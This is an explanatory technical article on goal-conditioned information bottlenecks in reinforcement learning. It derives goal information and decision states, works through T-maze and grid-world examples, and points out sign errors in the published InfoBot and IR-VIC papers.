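# Goal-conditioned information bottlenecks and the detection of decision states in reinforcement-learning agents

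## What a goal-conditioned policy is and what counts as a decision state

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment and receives reward for certain outcomes. Training shifts its behaviour towards whatever earned more reward. A goal-conditioned information bottleneck is an addition to that training for agents that must pursue many different goals. It subtracts a small penalty from the reward for every bit of information that the agent's actions carry about its current goal. The agent then does best by following one default behaviour for all its goals and using the goal only where the default would lose too much reward. In *InfoBot*, Goyal, Islam and colleagues (2019) use the term "decision states" for the places where such an agent departs from its default.

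For an agent in a maze, the state s is the cell it stands in, the actions a are the four moves (north, east, south, west), and the reward might be −1 for every step until it reaches a target cell, so that shorter routes score better. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. If the target never moves, a policy π(a|s) is enough. But if the target is chosen at random at the start of each episode (one run through the maze) and given to the agent as an extra input g, the agent needs a goal-conditioned policy π(a|s,g), which gives the probability of action a in state s when the goal is g.

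*Informational Constraints and Organisation of Behaviour* (Van Dijk, 2013) treats this set-up as a family of decision problems that share the same cells, moves and walls and differ only in their reward function. The goal is an index that identifies the reward function. It is usually a place, but "find more food" or "stay away from that corner" would fit the mathematics equally well.

An agent that is given a goal may not use it. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (Zhou, Dong and Kao, 2026) reports experiments on policies that learn from recorded data. Training on more distant goals made these policies less sensitive to the goal and more sensitive to the current state, even when the goal at test time was close by. It is therefore useful to measure how much a policy's actions depend on its goal, and information theory provides the measure.

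### Counting the bits

The entropy of a random variable X is the uncertainty about its value before anyone looks, in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), summed over the possible values x.

A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, four equally likely moves have 2 bits, and a move that is certain has none. The mutual information between X and Y is the average drop in uncertainty about X on learning Y:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

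where H(X|Y) is the entropy of X that remains, on average, for someone who knows Y. Mutual information is zero exactly when the two variables are independent, and it is symmetric: X reveals as much about Y as Y does about X. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two probability distributions p and q over the same values:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)], summed over the values x.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence D(p‖q) is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows as p puts weight on values to which q gives little. Exchanging p and q generally changes its value, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. It is infinite if p gives positive probability to a value to which q gives zero probability.

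Now average the goal-conditioned policy over the goals. The result is the default policy:

π0(a|s) = Σ p(g|s) π(a|s,g), summed over the goals g,

where p(g|s) is how often g is the current goal on the occasions when the agent is in s. This is what someone who can see the agent's position but does not know its goal should expect it to do next. The agent never has to act on the default policy itself. Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, describe it as a fictitious policy that represents the agent's "habit".

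Goal information is the mutual information between action and goal given the state, I(A;G|S). Conditioning on the state matters because knowing that the goal is in the east wing, for example, reveals very little about the agent's next move unless we also know where the agent is.

At a single state s, goal information is the entropy of the action without knowledge of the goal, minus the entropy with it. The first entropy is that of the default policy, −Σ π0(a|s) log₂ π0(a|s). Because π0 is an average over goals, this equals the average over goals of −Σ π(a|s,g) log₂ π0(a|s). The second entropy is the average over goals of −Σ π(a|s,g) log₂ π(a|s,g). Subtracting one from the other turns the two logarithms into the logarithm of a ratio, and what remains is a KL divergence:

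I(A;G|S=s) = Σ p(g|s) · KL(π(·|s,g) ‖ π0(·|s)), summed over the goals g.

Goal information at a state is therefore the KL divergence of the goal-conditioned policy from the default policy, averaged over goals. Averaging this over the states the agent visits gives I(A;G|S). The divergence is always finite because the default policy is a mixture that gives every goal's policy some positive weight. An agent that ignores its goal matches the default policy everywhere, so its goal information is zero. Van Dijk points out that goal information cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of actions, however many goals there are. For an agent with four moves, this limit is 2 bits.

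Strouse and colleagues also describe how to use the formula to estimate the quantity by sampling. One draws a goal, lets the agent run, computes the KL divergence at each step, and averages over steps and episodes.

### The stem and junction of a T-maze

A T-shaped corridor illustrates the measure. The agent starts at the foot of the T, and the goal is at the left or right end of the crossbar with equal probability. The stem has three cells below the junction, and the agent always takes the shortest route.

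| Where the agent is | Move if the goal is left | Move if the goal is right | Default policy | Goal information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any cell of the stem | up | up | up, always | 0 bits |
| The junction | left | right | left or right, half the time each | 1 bit |

In the stem, the policy gives "up" probability 1 under both goals, and so does the default, so the KL divergence is log₂(1/1) = 0. At the junction, the policy gives one move probability 1 and the default gives it ½, so the divergence is log₂(1/½) = 1 bit for either goal. Goyal and colleagues and Strouse and colleagues weight the default policy by p(g), the overall frequency of each goal, while the exact definition of conditional mutual information uses p(g|s). This makes no difference here, because the agent passes through the stem and the junction equally often under both goals, and p(g|s) is therefore ½ in all these cells,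 which equals p(g). The two weightings can give different results in states that the agent reaches more often under some goals than under others.

The average goal information over these four steps is 0.25 bits per step, but an agent that relied slightly on its goal at every step could have the same average. Finding decision states therefore requires the goal-information profile, which lists the value at each state or step separately. Here the profile is 0, 0, 0, 1.

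Real policies are rarely this clean. If the agent turns the correct way only nine times in ten, goal information at the junction falls to about 0.53 bits. If it always turns correctly but the goal is on the left in nine episodes out of ten, the figure is about 0.47 bits. In that case a left turn is only 0.15 bits from the default, while the rare right turn is 3.3 bits from it. (The 2-bit ceiling applies to the average over goals, so a single goal can exceed it.) Goyal and colleagues compare this kind of asymmetry to driving. At a familiar intersection, a driver turns towards work more or less automatically and has to override that habit to reach a less routine destination. A decision state is one where the goal-conditioned policy departs markedly from the default. The definition doesn't specify how many bits count as a marked departure, so any map with a sharp line between decision states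 and the rest depends on a threshold that somebody chose.

Because mutual information is symmetric, the same profile also describes what an onlooker learns. Someone watching the agent climb the stem learns nothing about its goal until the junction, where a single move reveals it completely. *What do You Want to do Today?* (Van Dijk, Polani and Nehaniv, 2010) describes both readings. An agent with low goal information keeps its options open for as long as possible, and the same behaviour conceals its goal for as long as possible.

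### Decision states and graph bottleneck states

Researchers looked for special places in mazes before anyone measured goal information. Hierarchical reinforcement learning splits a long task into shorter ones, so it needs subgoals, and a popular candidate is a state that many paths must cross. *Enhancing Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning through Change Point Detection in Time Series* (2025) describes such states as lying on many successful trajectories and few unsuccessful ones, with the doorway between two rooms as the usual example. The overview *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) adds the example of a key that opens up a new region once the agent has picked it up. Most algorithms for finding these states start from a graph whose nodes are states and whose edges join states the agent can move between. Q-Cut, for instance, searches for edges whose removal splits the graph into parts,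 which requires only the maze's layout.

Every cell in the stem of the T-maze is a graph bottleneck state, because blocking it cuts the agent off from both ends of the crossbar. The junction is also a graph bottleneck state, but it is the only one of these states where the two goals require different moves. Goyal and colleagues use this maze to argue that graph bottleneck states create unnecessary subgoals, and that decision states identify the useful ones more selectively.

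Whether a fork is a decision state depends on which goals the agent might receive. The junction is the only cell with three exits, but if both goals were in the left arm, the agent would turn left there every time, and its action at the junction would carry no information about the goal.

Which states are decision states also depends on the agent. Strouse and colleagues trained agents in an open 5×5 grid whose two goals were the top corners. No cell in such a grid is a graph bottleneck state, because there is always a way around it. An agent penalized for goal information went up as far as it could and turned only when it had to, so its decisions came late. An agent rewarded for goal information went left or right from its first move. Both routes are equally short from most cells, so the two agents performed equally well even though their decision states were in different places.

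A trained agent may use information about its goal early, or often, in states where the task doesn't require it. Van Dijk, Polani and Nehaniv therefore work with a minimum. Their "relevant goal information" is the least goal information with which any policy can reach a given level of reward, and they interpret the states where it is high as "necessary decision points". The goal information of an ordinary trained agent is less suitable for studying what the task requires, but it is useful for studying what that particular agent does.

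The word "bottleneck" has two unrelated meanings in this literature. A graph bottleneck state is a place in the environment, like a doorway. An information bottleneck is a restriction inside the agent that limits how much information about the goal can affect its action. The second sense comes from a method that compresses an input while keeping what it reveals about some target. Goyal and colleagues note that they use the term more loosely, because their agent has no target to predict and instead keeps whatever information helps it earn reward. An agent can have a tight information bottleneck in an environment with no graph bottleneck states, as the open grid shows.

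### Where the idea comes from

The measure began in artificial-life research, where van Dijk, Polani and Nehaniv hypothesised that organisms limit the information they process because processing it uses energy. A year later, in *Grounding subgoals in information transitions*, van Dijk and Polani (2011) proposed the states where an agent needs new goal information as subgoals, explicitly as an alternative to graph bottleneck states. Strouse and colleagues used the same quantity to get an agent to hide its intentions from a rival, or show them to a partner, without a model of either. Goyal and colleagues brought the penalty into deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network represents the policy, and used decision states to guide exploration in new mazes. *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL* (2019) obtains a closely related penalty by withholding goal information from the default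 policy. Terminology varies (Strouse and colleagues write "action information" and "base policy", Zhou and colleagues "action-goal mutual information"), but the quantity I(A;G|S) is the same.

In a T-maze with a known policy, it is easy to see where the goal matters without calculating anything. This is harder with a trained network, whose states may be camera images and whose goals may be too many to average over. Goal information then has to be estimated, and the estimate could be wrong in ways that would not show up in a four-cell corridor. This raises the question of whether the estimated measure finds the places where the goal affects the agent's behaviour.

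## The penalty on goal information and what its mathematics guarantees

An agent with a goal-conditioned information bottleneck learns to maximize

J = E[r] − β·I(A;G|S),

where E[r] is its expected reward and β, a positive number, sets the price of a bit. Since goal information is an average KL divergence from the default policy, Goyal and colleagues also write the objective as a reward with a deduction at every step:

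J = E[r − β·KL(π(·|s,g) ‖ π0(·|s))].

The junction of the T-maze shows how the price changes behaviour. Suppose the correct end of the crossbar is worth 1 and the wrong end 0, and the agent turns the correct way with probability p. Its expected reward is p and its goal information is 1 − H(p) bits, where H(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. So J = p − β(1 − H(p)), which is largest at

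p = 1/(1 + 2^(−1/β)).

At β = 0.1 the agent turns correctly more than 99.9% of the time, at β = 0.25 about 94%, and at β = 1 only two times in three. When the goals are equally likely, no finite β brings p down to exactly ½, because small departures from the default require very little information (0.03 bits to turn correctly 60% of the time) while the reward rises in proportion to p. But if the goal is on the left in nine episodes out of ten, then at any β above about 0.32 the agent does best by always turning left and ignoring the goal.

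The general solution has the same form. For a given default policy, the best goal-conditioned policy is proportional to π0(a|s)·2^(Q(s,a,g)/β), where Q(s,a,g) is the reward the agent can expect after action a, minus the information penalties still to come.

### The gradient of the penalty

Training moves the network's weights θ in the direction that raises J, so it needs the gradient of goal information with respect to θ. Strouse and colleagues start from

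I(A;G|S) = Σ p(g) p(s|g) · KL(π(·|s,g) ‖ π0(·|s)), summed over goals g and states s.

The weights affect p(s|g), which is how often the agent visits s when its goal is g, and they also affect the KL divergence once the agent is there. The product rule gives

∇I = Σ p(g) [∇p(s|g)] · KL + Σ p(g) p(s|g) · ∇KL.

The ∇KL term is an average over visited states, so the agent's own episodes are enough to estimate it. Subtracting the term makes the agent rely less on the goal in its current state.

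The term with ∇p(s|g) depends on how a change in policy alters the states the agent reaches. Strouse and colleagues use the identity ∇p = p·∇log p to calculate it without modelling that effect. The probability of an episode is a product of the policy's probabilities and the environment's. The environment's probabilities do not depend on θ, so the gradient of their logarithms is zero and only ∇log π remains. This is the standard calculation for training a policy on reward, with the KL divergence in place of the reward.

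For an agent that minimizes goal information, the update at step t is therefore

R̃ₜ·∇log π(aₜ|sₜ,g) − β·∇KL(π(·|sₜ,g) ‖ π0(·|sₜ)),

where R̃ₜ is the sum of the adjusted rewards r̃ = r − β·KL from step t to the end of the episode, with later steps discounted by a factor γ. Because R̃ₜ includes later information costs as well as later rewards, the update steers the agent towards states where it will need its goal less. In one of Strouse and colleagues' games, this pressure led some agents to take a longer route that kept their goal hidden for longer. They point out that Distral, an earlier method for sharing behaviour between tasks, uses only the adjusted return and leaves out the direct term −β·∇KL.

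### Sending the goal through a code

Computing π0 requires averaging the policy over all goals at every state, which is impractical when there are many goals or the goals are continuous. Goyal and colleagues therefore split the network into an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes the state and goal and outputs a distribution p(z|s,g), from which the agent draws a code Z. The decoder takes the state and Z and outputs the action probabilities, so the goal can affect the action only through Z.

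This makes the goal information in the code an upper limit on the goal information in the action:

I(A;G|S) ≤ I(Z;G|S).

This is the data-processing inequality, and the proof is short. Expand the information that Z and A jointly carry about the goal in two ways:

I(Z;G|S) + I(A;G|Z,S) = I(A;G|S) + I(Z;G|A,S).

The term I(A;G|Z,S) is zero because, given the state and the code, the action does not depend on the goal. The term I(Z;G|A,S) cannot be negative, so the inequality follows. This second term is also the size of the gap, and it measures the goal information in the code that the action does not reveal. In the stem of the T-maze, for instance, the code could identify the goal completely while the decoder moved the agent up whatever the goal was.

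The inequality requires that the decoder have no other source of information about the goal. *IR-VIC* (Modhe, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2019) applies the same bottleneck to options, which are learned sub-policies. The agent selects an option at the start of an episode and follows it to the end of the episode. The sequence of states so far can reveal which option the agent is following, so a decoder with memory could recover the option without the code. *IR-VIC* therefore gives memory only to the encoder.

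One obstacle remains. The information in the code depends on the average code, p(z|s) = Σ p(g|s) p(z|s,g), which again requires a sum over all goals. Goyal and colleagues replace it with a reference distribution q, usually the unit Gaussian (a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 in each dimension). To see what this does, split the logarithm inside the KL divergence:

log [p(z|s,g)/q(z)] = log [p(z|s,g)/p(z|s)] + log [p(z|s)/q(z)].

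Averaging over codes and goals turns this into

average over goals of KL(p(z|s,g) ‖ q) = I(Z;G|S=s) + KL(p(z|s) ‖ q).

The last term measures the mismatch between the average code and q. *Dynamic Bottleneck for Robust Self-Supervised Exploration* (2021) writes out the same term for a code that compresses states and actions. The term cannot be negative, so the left-hand side is at least I(Z;G|S=s), which is at least I(A;G|S=s). Training with r − β·KL(p(z|s,g) ‖ q) therefore maximizes a lower bound on J. The KL divergence between two Gaussians has a simple formula, so each step takes very little computation.

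Comparing the action probabilities directly with a learned default policy, as in *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL*, also gives an upper bound on goal information, without a code. The bound exceeds the true value by the KL divergence of the true default policy from the learned one. Modhe and colleagues considered limiting the information in the actions directly but found that it often hurt convergence.

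### Two reversed signs in InfoBot

The main text of *InfoBot* prints two signs the wrong way round. Its equation 3 replaces the average code with q and puts "≥" between I(Z;G|S) and the result, where "≤" is correct. Goyal and colleagues justify the step with

Σ p(z|s) log p(z|s) ≥ Σ p(z|s) log q(z|s),

which is true. But these sums enter the equation with a minus sign, so putting q in place of p can only increase the total. Their appendix has the inequality the right way round, and so does the objective they go on to derive. The IR-VIC paper contains the opposite slip: its main text is right and its appendix prints "≥".

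The other error would affect training. Goyal and colleagues define the adjusted reward as r + β·KL, but their β is positive and their objective subtracts goal information, so it has to be r − β·KL. They probably copied the plus sign from the paper they cite for the update, where it is correct because Strouse and colleagues write the objective as E[r] + β·I(A;G|S) and make β negative when the agent should hide its goal. An agent trained on the printed version would receive a penalty for using its goal in the current state and a bonus for reaching states where it uses the goal more. Goyal and colleagues describe the update in terms of a "low need for encoding goal information", which fits the minus sign.

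The printed update also lacks the gradient symbol before log π. The paper alone doesn't show whether the experiments used the wrong formula, and InfoBot's code was not public, so Modhe and colleagues had to write their own version.

### What the score at a state contains

Maps of decision states made with this method usually colour each state by KL(p(z|s,g) ‖ q), averaged over goals. This score equals the goal information in the code plus the mismatch between p(z|s) and q, so a state can score high even when its code carries no goal information.

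For a one-dimensional code with mean μ and variance σ², the divergence from the unit Gaussian is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). The natural logarithm gives the result in nats, the unit most deep-learning software uses; one nat is about 1.44 bits. The table shows four codes, all with variance 1, for a state with two equally likely goals.

| Mean of the code for each goal | Score | Goal information in the code | Mismatch |
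|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 nats | 0 nats | 0 nats |
| 1 and 1 | 0.5 nats | 0 nats | 0.5 nats |
| 1 and −1 | 0.5 nats | 0.34 nats | 0.16 nats |
| 3 and −3 | 4.5 nats | 0.69 nats | 3.81 nats |

A code with mean 1 for both goals carries no information about the goal, yet it has the same score as one that carries about half a bit. In the last row, the goal can be identified almost perfectly from the code, so the code carries about 0.69 nats (1 bit) of information about the goal, but the score is more than six times that.

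Training reduces the mismatch. A code that is the same for every goal can move to the unit Gaussian without losing reward, because the decoder can adapt. How close it gets depends on β and the length of training. When β is small, the pressure is weak, and there is no reason to expect the remaining mismatch to be the same at every state.

The mismatch can also contain information about the state. Goyal and colleagues write the reference distribution as q(Z|S), which could differ from state to state, but in their experiments they use the same unit Gaussian everywhere. The average score over all states is then

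I(Z;G|S) + I(Z;S) + KL(p(z) ‖ q),

where p(z) is the average code over all states and goals. The middle term charges the encoder for passing on facts about the state, even though the decoder receives the state anyway. In their multi-room mazes there is a further complication. The agent sees only a small patch around itself, and its "goal" input is its position relative to the target, which changes at every step. That input can help the agent work out where it is as well as where to go, and the score counts both uses.

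Since the score is an upper bound, a score near zero proves that the action carries almost no goal information at that state, provided the average covers the goals of interest. A high score proves nothing by itself. To show that a state really is a decision state, one needs a lower bound, and *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (2026) derives one from Pinsker's inequality, which limits how small a KL divergence can be when two probabilities differ. Adapted to a single state, it works as follows. Choose any set of actions, such as "left" alone, and let P_g be the probability that the agent takes one of them under goal g. Then

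I(A;G|S=s) ≥ 2 × (variance of P_g across goals), in nats.

At the T-maze junction, the probability of "left" is 1 for one goal and 0 for the other. The variance is ¼, so the bound is 0.5 nats, compared with a true value of 0.69.

With a few discrete actions, it's often simpler to run the finished policy on a sample of goals at each state and compute the divergence of the resulting action distributions from their average. This would take a lot of computation at every training step, but much less when the aim is only to inspect a trained agent. Zhou and colleagues instead measure how much the action changes under a very small change to the goal. They caution that this is not an estimate of I(A;G|S). Because the measure is local, it could be close to zero at a junction where replacing one distant goal with another would reverse the agent's turn.

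Some versions of the bottleneck can't produce a goal-information profile. *Dual Goal Representations* (2025) includes a baseline encoder that receives the goal but not the state and has the same penalty towards the unit Gaussian. For a given goal, the code therefore has the same distribution in every state, and the same KL divergence from q.

### Which goals count at a state

Weighting the goals by p(g|s) and by p(g) gave the same result in the T-maze with short arms, but the results differ when the arms are longer. Suppose one corridor cell lies between the junction and each end, and the agent starts at the foot of the T and always turns the correct way. It then enters the left corridor cell only when its goal is on the left. Weighting by actual visits, p(g|s), therefore gives the left goal all the weight in that cell, so the default policy there is "left" and the goal information is 0 bits.

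Strouse et al. and Goyal et al. weight goals by their overall frequencies p(g). In the left arm, this gives the right goal half the weight, even though the agent never goes there with that goal. If the policy would turn back for the right goal, the default is half "left" and half "right", and the result is 1 bit. The excess over the exact value is again a mismatch, here between the default computed from actual visits and the one computed with equal weights.

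Random starting points give a third answer. Suppose the agent is equally likely to start in any of the six cells that aren't ends of the crossbar. It passes through the left arm from all six cells when the goal is on the left, but is in that arm only if it starts there when the goal is on the right. The left goal therefore accounts for six out of seven visits to the left arm, and the goal information is about 0.59 bits.

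| State | Fixed start, goals weighted by visits | Random start, goals weighted by visits | Both goals weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stem | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Junction | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Arm | 0 bits | 0.59 bits | 1 bit |

Equal weighting has a practical problem when the start is fixed. The agent has never been in the left arm with the right goal, so training has never shaped its behaviour in that situation. The goal information in the arm is about 0.55 bits if the agent picks one of the four moves at random there, but 0 if it keeps moving left. This difference reflects how the network generalizes and would not affect any episode that starts at the foot of the T.

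Random starts reduce this problem by giving the agent experience of many combinations of state and goal. Strouse and colleagues used them in their open grid, and Modhe and colleagues used them to draw their maps. But when Modhe and colleagues reused their measure in a new maze, they had no record of which options would lead to a given state, so they assumed that all options were equally likely there. They acknowledge that this is "not true in general".

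Both weightings are valid. Weighting by visits measures how much an onlooker who knows the agent's position would learn about its goal from its next move, while equal weighting measures how much the agent's move at that position would vary if someone changed its goal.

Zhou and colleagues assign goals to recorded data afterwards, taking the goal for each step to be the state the agent reached k steps later. They prove that the goal information of the recorded actions cannot increase as k grows. It falls when different first moves lead to the same later state. For example, a robot can put three objects in their places in up to six orders, and one cannot tell from the final arrangement which object it moved first. The same recorded behaviour can therefore have high goal information for nearby goals and low goal information for distant ones.

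### A lower bound on the total

However the agent behaves, it cannot reach different goals reliably without using a certain amount of goal information along the way. Modhe and colleagues prove this for options, and the argument carries over to goals. It assumes that the starting state reveals nothing about the goal, and that the environment responds to a given move in the same way whatever the goal is. For an episode with states S₀, S₁, …, S_T, the claim is

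I(G;S_T|S₀) ≤ Σ I(Aₜ;G|Sₜ,S₀), summed over the steps t = 0 to T−1.

The left-hand side measures how much the final state reveals about the goal to someone who knows the starting state. The right-hand side is the total goal information of the actions.

The proof works backwards from the end of the episode. The final state depends on the goal only through the previous state and the action taken there, so by the data-processing inequality

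I(G;S_T|S₀) ≤ I(G;S_{T−1},A_{T−1}|S₀).

The right-hand side is the sum of what the previous state reveals and what the action adds:

I(G;S_{T−1}|S₀) + I(A_{T−1};G|S_{T−1},S₀).

The same two steps apply to S_{T−1}, then to S_{T−2}, and so on. Each round adds the goal information of one more action, until only I(G;S₀|S₀) is left, which is zero. (Modhe and colleagues print an equals sign in this recursion where "≤" is needed, but their conclusion is correct.)

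If there are four equally likely goals in different places and the agent always reaches the right one, its final state identifies the goal completely, so its actions must carry at least 2 bits of goal information in total. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time needs at least 1.37 bits. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, an agent that ignores its goal and heads for one of the four places earns 0.25 on average, while one that always succeeds earns at most 1 − 2β after the penalty. When β is above 0.375, the agent that ignores its goal scores higher.

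The bound can also be used to check measurements. The score is never lower than the goal information, so the scores over an average episode must add up to at least the information the final states contain about the goal. If the total is lower, the calculation contains an error.

The bound also helps explain a failure that Modhe and colleagues observed. Their agent has no external reward. It learns options whose final states reveal which option it followed, with a penalty of β times the option information in its actions. The bound says that the final state can reveal no more about the option than the total option information in the actions, so at β = 1 the agent's gain can never exceed the penalty. At this setting, the agent sometimes learned no options at all, and the information fell to zero in every state.

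### Whether the penalty concentrates goal information

A bound on the total goal information does not limit how many states that information is spread across. Modhe and colleagues acknowledge that their bound does not by itself imply useful subgoals.

Strouse and colleagues' open 5×5 grid, with its goals in the two top corners, makes a good test if the agent always starts in the middle of the bottom row. Every shortest route has four moves up and two sideways. One agent turns towards its goal on the first move, and another goes up to the top row before it turns. Both use exactly 1 bit of goal information per episode if the calculation weights goals by visits, because the agent's position reveals its goal after the turn.

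A third agent can spread the same bit over five cells. In each cell of the middle column, it either turns towards its goal or continues up. Its probability of turning is 1/5, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and 1, from bottom to top. A turn reveals the goal and a move up reveals nothing, so these probabilities are also the goal information at each cell in bits. The agent is equally likely to turn in each of the five cells, so each contributes 0.2 bits to the average episode, and the total is again 1 bit. All three agents receive the same reward and the same penalty, so without discounting the objective does not favour the agent with a single decision state.

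Discounting breaks the tie in favour of a late turn, since later penalties count for less. Weighting the goals equally favours a late turn more strongly. The agent is then penalized wherever its policy would differ between the two goals, even if its position has already revealed its goal. An agent that goes up first is penalized 1 bit for each of its two sideways moves, or 2 bits in total. An agent that moves sideways first is penalized 1 bit for each of its six moves, or 6 bits in total, because on its way up the left edge it would have turned right for the other goal. The lower bound on the total doesn't account for this difference, which comes from the weighting of goals and helps explain why the penalized agents in Strouse and colleagues' experiment put off their turns.

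The penalty per bit, β, also separates states by how much value a wrong move would lose. Suppose two goals are equally likely at a state and call for different moves, and the correct move is worth d more than the wrong one. If the default policy chooses each move with equal probability, the best policy takes the correct move with probability 1/(1 + 2^(−d/β)). Without a penalty, the best policy would use the full bit however small d was. With the penalty, it uses about 0.001 bits when d is a tenth of β, 0.08 bits when d equals β, and 0.8 bits when d is five times β. Goal information therefore stays high only where a wrong move loses several times β. If such states are rare, the profile has a few clear peaks, but if most states are like this, goal information is spread over most of the episode. Raising β removes the lower peaks first, so the set of decision states depends on the researcher's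 choice of β.

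## Exact calculations in small grid worlds

In a small maze with a known layout, a computer can store the whole goal-conditioned policy as a table and calculate goal information directly from its definition, without a latent code, a reference distribution or sampled goals. Van Dijk and colleagues used this approach in a grid of six rooms to find the minimum goal information an agent needs for a given level of reward, and where in the maze the agent needs that information.

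### Finding the policy that needs the fewest bits

With β as the price of a bit, the calculation looks for the policy that maximizes

E[U] − β·I(A;G|S),

where U(s,a,g) is the discounted reward the agent can expect after action a in state s when its goal is g. (Van Dijk and colleagues attach β to the reward instead, so a large β in their paper means that information is cheap.)

Rate-distortion theory, a branch of information theory, deals with a similar problem: how few bits a channel can carry if the errors in its output must stay below some level. In the maze, the channel runs from the goal to the action, and an error is a move with a low expected reward. The standard solution, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, assumes that the cost of each error is fixed. But the cost of a wrong move in a maze depends on what the agent does next, so it changes whenever the policy changes. The algorithm therefore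 alternates with value iteration, a standard method for calculating expected rewards. Each round has three steps:

1. Average the current policy over goals to get the default policy π0(a|s).
2. Recalculate U(s,a,g) for every state, action and goal, as the reward for the move plus the discounted value of the state it leads to.
3. Make the new policy proportional to π0(a|s)·2^(U(s,a,g)/β).

The rounds continue until the policy stops changing. Van Dijk derives the third step in his thesis, but the exponent in the printed formula has a minus sign by mistake. The derivative gives a plus sign, and a minus sign would make the formula favour the worst moves.

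A single room shows what the algorithm does. Suppose the agent starts in the south-west corner, and the goal is equally likely to be beyond either of two doorways. The east doorway is six cells east and three north of the start, and the north doorway is three cells east and six north. In the cell three east and one north of the start, the best move towards the north doorway is north, while north and east are equally good for the east doorway. An agent that picks at random among its best moves uses 0.31 bits of goal information in this cell, although it could go north for both goals and use none.

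The algorithm removes this waste even when β is close to zero. The third step then allows only the best moves for the current goal and divides the probability between them in proportion to the default policy. North is already the more common move, so each round makes it more common still.

| Round | Probability of north if the goal is beyond the east doorway | Probability of north in the default policy | Goal information |
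|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/2 | 3/4 | 0.31 bits |
| 1 | 3/4 | 7/8 | 0.14 bits |
| 2 | 7/8 | 15/16 | 0.07 bits |
| 3 | 15/16 | 31/32 | 0.03 bits |

In the end the agent always goes north from this cell. This loses no reward, because both routes to the east doorway are equally short.

### Why the peaks are not in the doorways

In the six-room grid, the goal was equally likely to be any cell in the rooms. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, with a discount factor of 0.9, and stayed in place if it tried to move into a wall. When van Dijk and colleagues varied the penalty on information, they found that the agent could get close to 90% of the best possible performance with half the goal information that the best performance required.

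Even an optimal agent needs little information about its goal at each step. In the larger maze in van Dijk's thesis, such an agent needs 1.06 bits of goal information per move on average, while identifying one of the maze's roughly 675 possible goals takes 9.4 bits.

In the six-room map for the best-performing policy, values are highest in front of doorways, sometimes several cells away, and especially at "crossing points" between different doorways. The agent often needs less goal information in the doorways themselves than in the cells next to them, which is surprising if one thinks of a doorway as the typical decision state.

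One reason is that an agent in a doorway can usefully go only forwards or back, so its action can carry at most 1 bit about the goal. In the middle of a room, all four moves may be useful, and the limit is 2 bits. Having fewer useful moves also lowers the values along walls. Values are also low in outlying cells, because most goals lie in the same direction from there. Another explanation, given in the thesis, is that an agent rarely enters an outlying cell unless its goal is nearby, but this matters only if the calculation weights goals by visits.

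The other reason is that the agent delays its choice. In the room with two doorways, the shortest routes to both include three moves east and three moves north. The agent can make those six moves without using its goal, and they bring it to the cell directly west of one doorway and directly south of the other. The two routes first require different moves in that cell, so the agent uses its whole bit there and has made its choice three cells before it reaches either doorway.

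This cell is in the middle of an open room, so it is not a graph bottleneck state. The peak is there because the policy minimizes goal information. Van Dijk compared the paths of such a policy with those of an agent that chooses at random among its best moves. The minimizing agent kept to a lattice of preferred lines that ran straight to the doorways, a pattern he calls "ritualised behaviour".

The exact minimum for goal information also depends on how heavily information about the agent's position is penalized. Van Dijk and colleagues penalized both kinds of information and varied the balance between them. Van Dijk reports that the two kinds can partly replace each other in agents that perform less than perfectly. An agent that keeps closer track of its position can use less information about its goal and still earn the same reward.

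### Information that earlier moves had not used

The total goal information at a state includes anything the agent's action reveals about its goal, even if its earlier moves had already revealed it. An agent halfway along a corridor may have decided long ago which way to go. To an onlooker who sees only its current position, though, its next move is still informative. Van Dijk and colleagues therefore define "new" goal information as

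I(Aₜ;G | A₀, …, Aₜ₋₁, sₜ),

which is how much the next move reveals to someone who has also seen all the earlier ones.

The T-maze with one corridor cell on each side of the junction and random starting points is small enough to work through by hand. On two out of seven visits to the left arm, the agent has just started there and its next move reveals its goal. On the other five, it has already shown that it is going left. On two out of ten visits to the junction, the agent is crossing from one arm to the other, and its next move reveals nothing new.

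| State | Total goal information | New goal information |
|---|---|---|
| Stem | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Junction | 1 bit | 0.8 bits |
| Arm | 0.59 bits | 0.29 bits |

Most of the information at the junction is new, while about half of the information in the arm repeats an earlier decision.

In the six-room grid, van Dijk and colleagues averaged new goal information over sequences of up to five steps. Every cell with high new goal information also had high total goal information, but some cells with high totals did not have high new information. The two highest totals were almost equal, but the cell in front of a doorway had clearly more new information than the other. The biggest changes were "at doorways and at corners". An agent that has just stepped into a doorway will nearly always continue through it, so "at doorways" presumably includes the cells on either side.

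This partly supports the intuition about doorways. Before the agent leaves a room, it only needs to know which exit to take. Once it enters the next room, it instead needs to know where in that room its goal is. The amount of goal information may be similar before and after, but the content is different.

Van Dijk's thesis also measures the reverse quantity, the goal information that earlier moves used and the current move does not. Both quantities are high around doorways, where the agent replaces one fact about its goal with another. At the crossing points, new information peaks but discarded information doesn't, because the agent needs an additional fact and still needs the ones it was using. Van Dijk concludes that there are two kinds of transition state, and that a search for graph bottlenecks would find only the kind found around doorways.

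These maps from the thesis are not fully exact. There are too many possible histories to list, so van Dijk sampled them. For each sampled history, he used the known policy to calculate the probability of each goal after each move. The only error comes from the limited number of samples.

### Transition states as subgoals

*Grounding subgoals in information transitions* uses transition states as subgoals and builds options from them automatically. Each option ends when the agent reaches its subgoal, so the agent can follow several options in one episode. In the two-doorway room, for example, one option could take the agent to the crossing point and another from there to a doorway. The agent would need to consult its goal only when choosing the next option.

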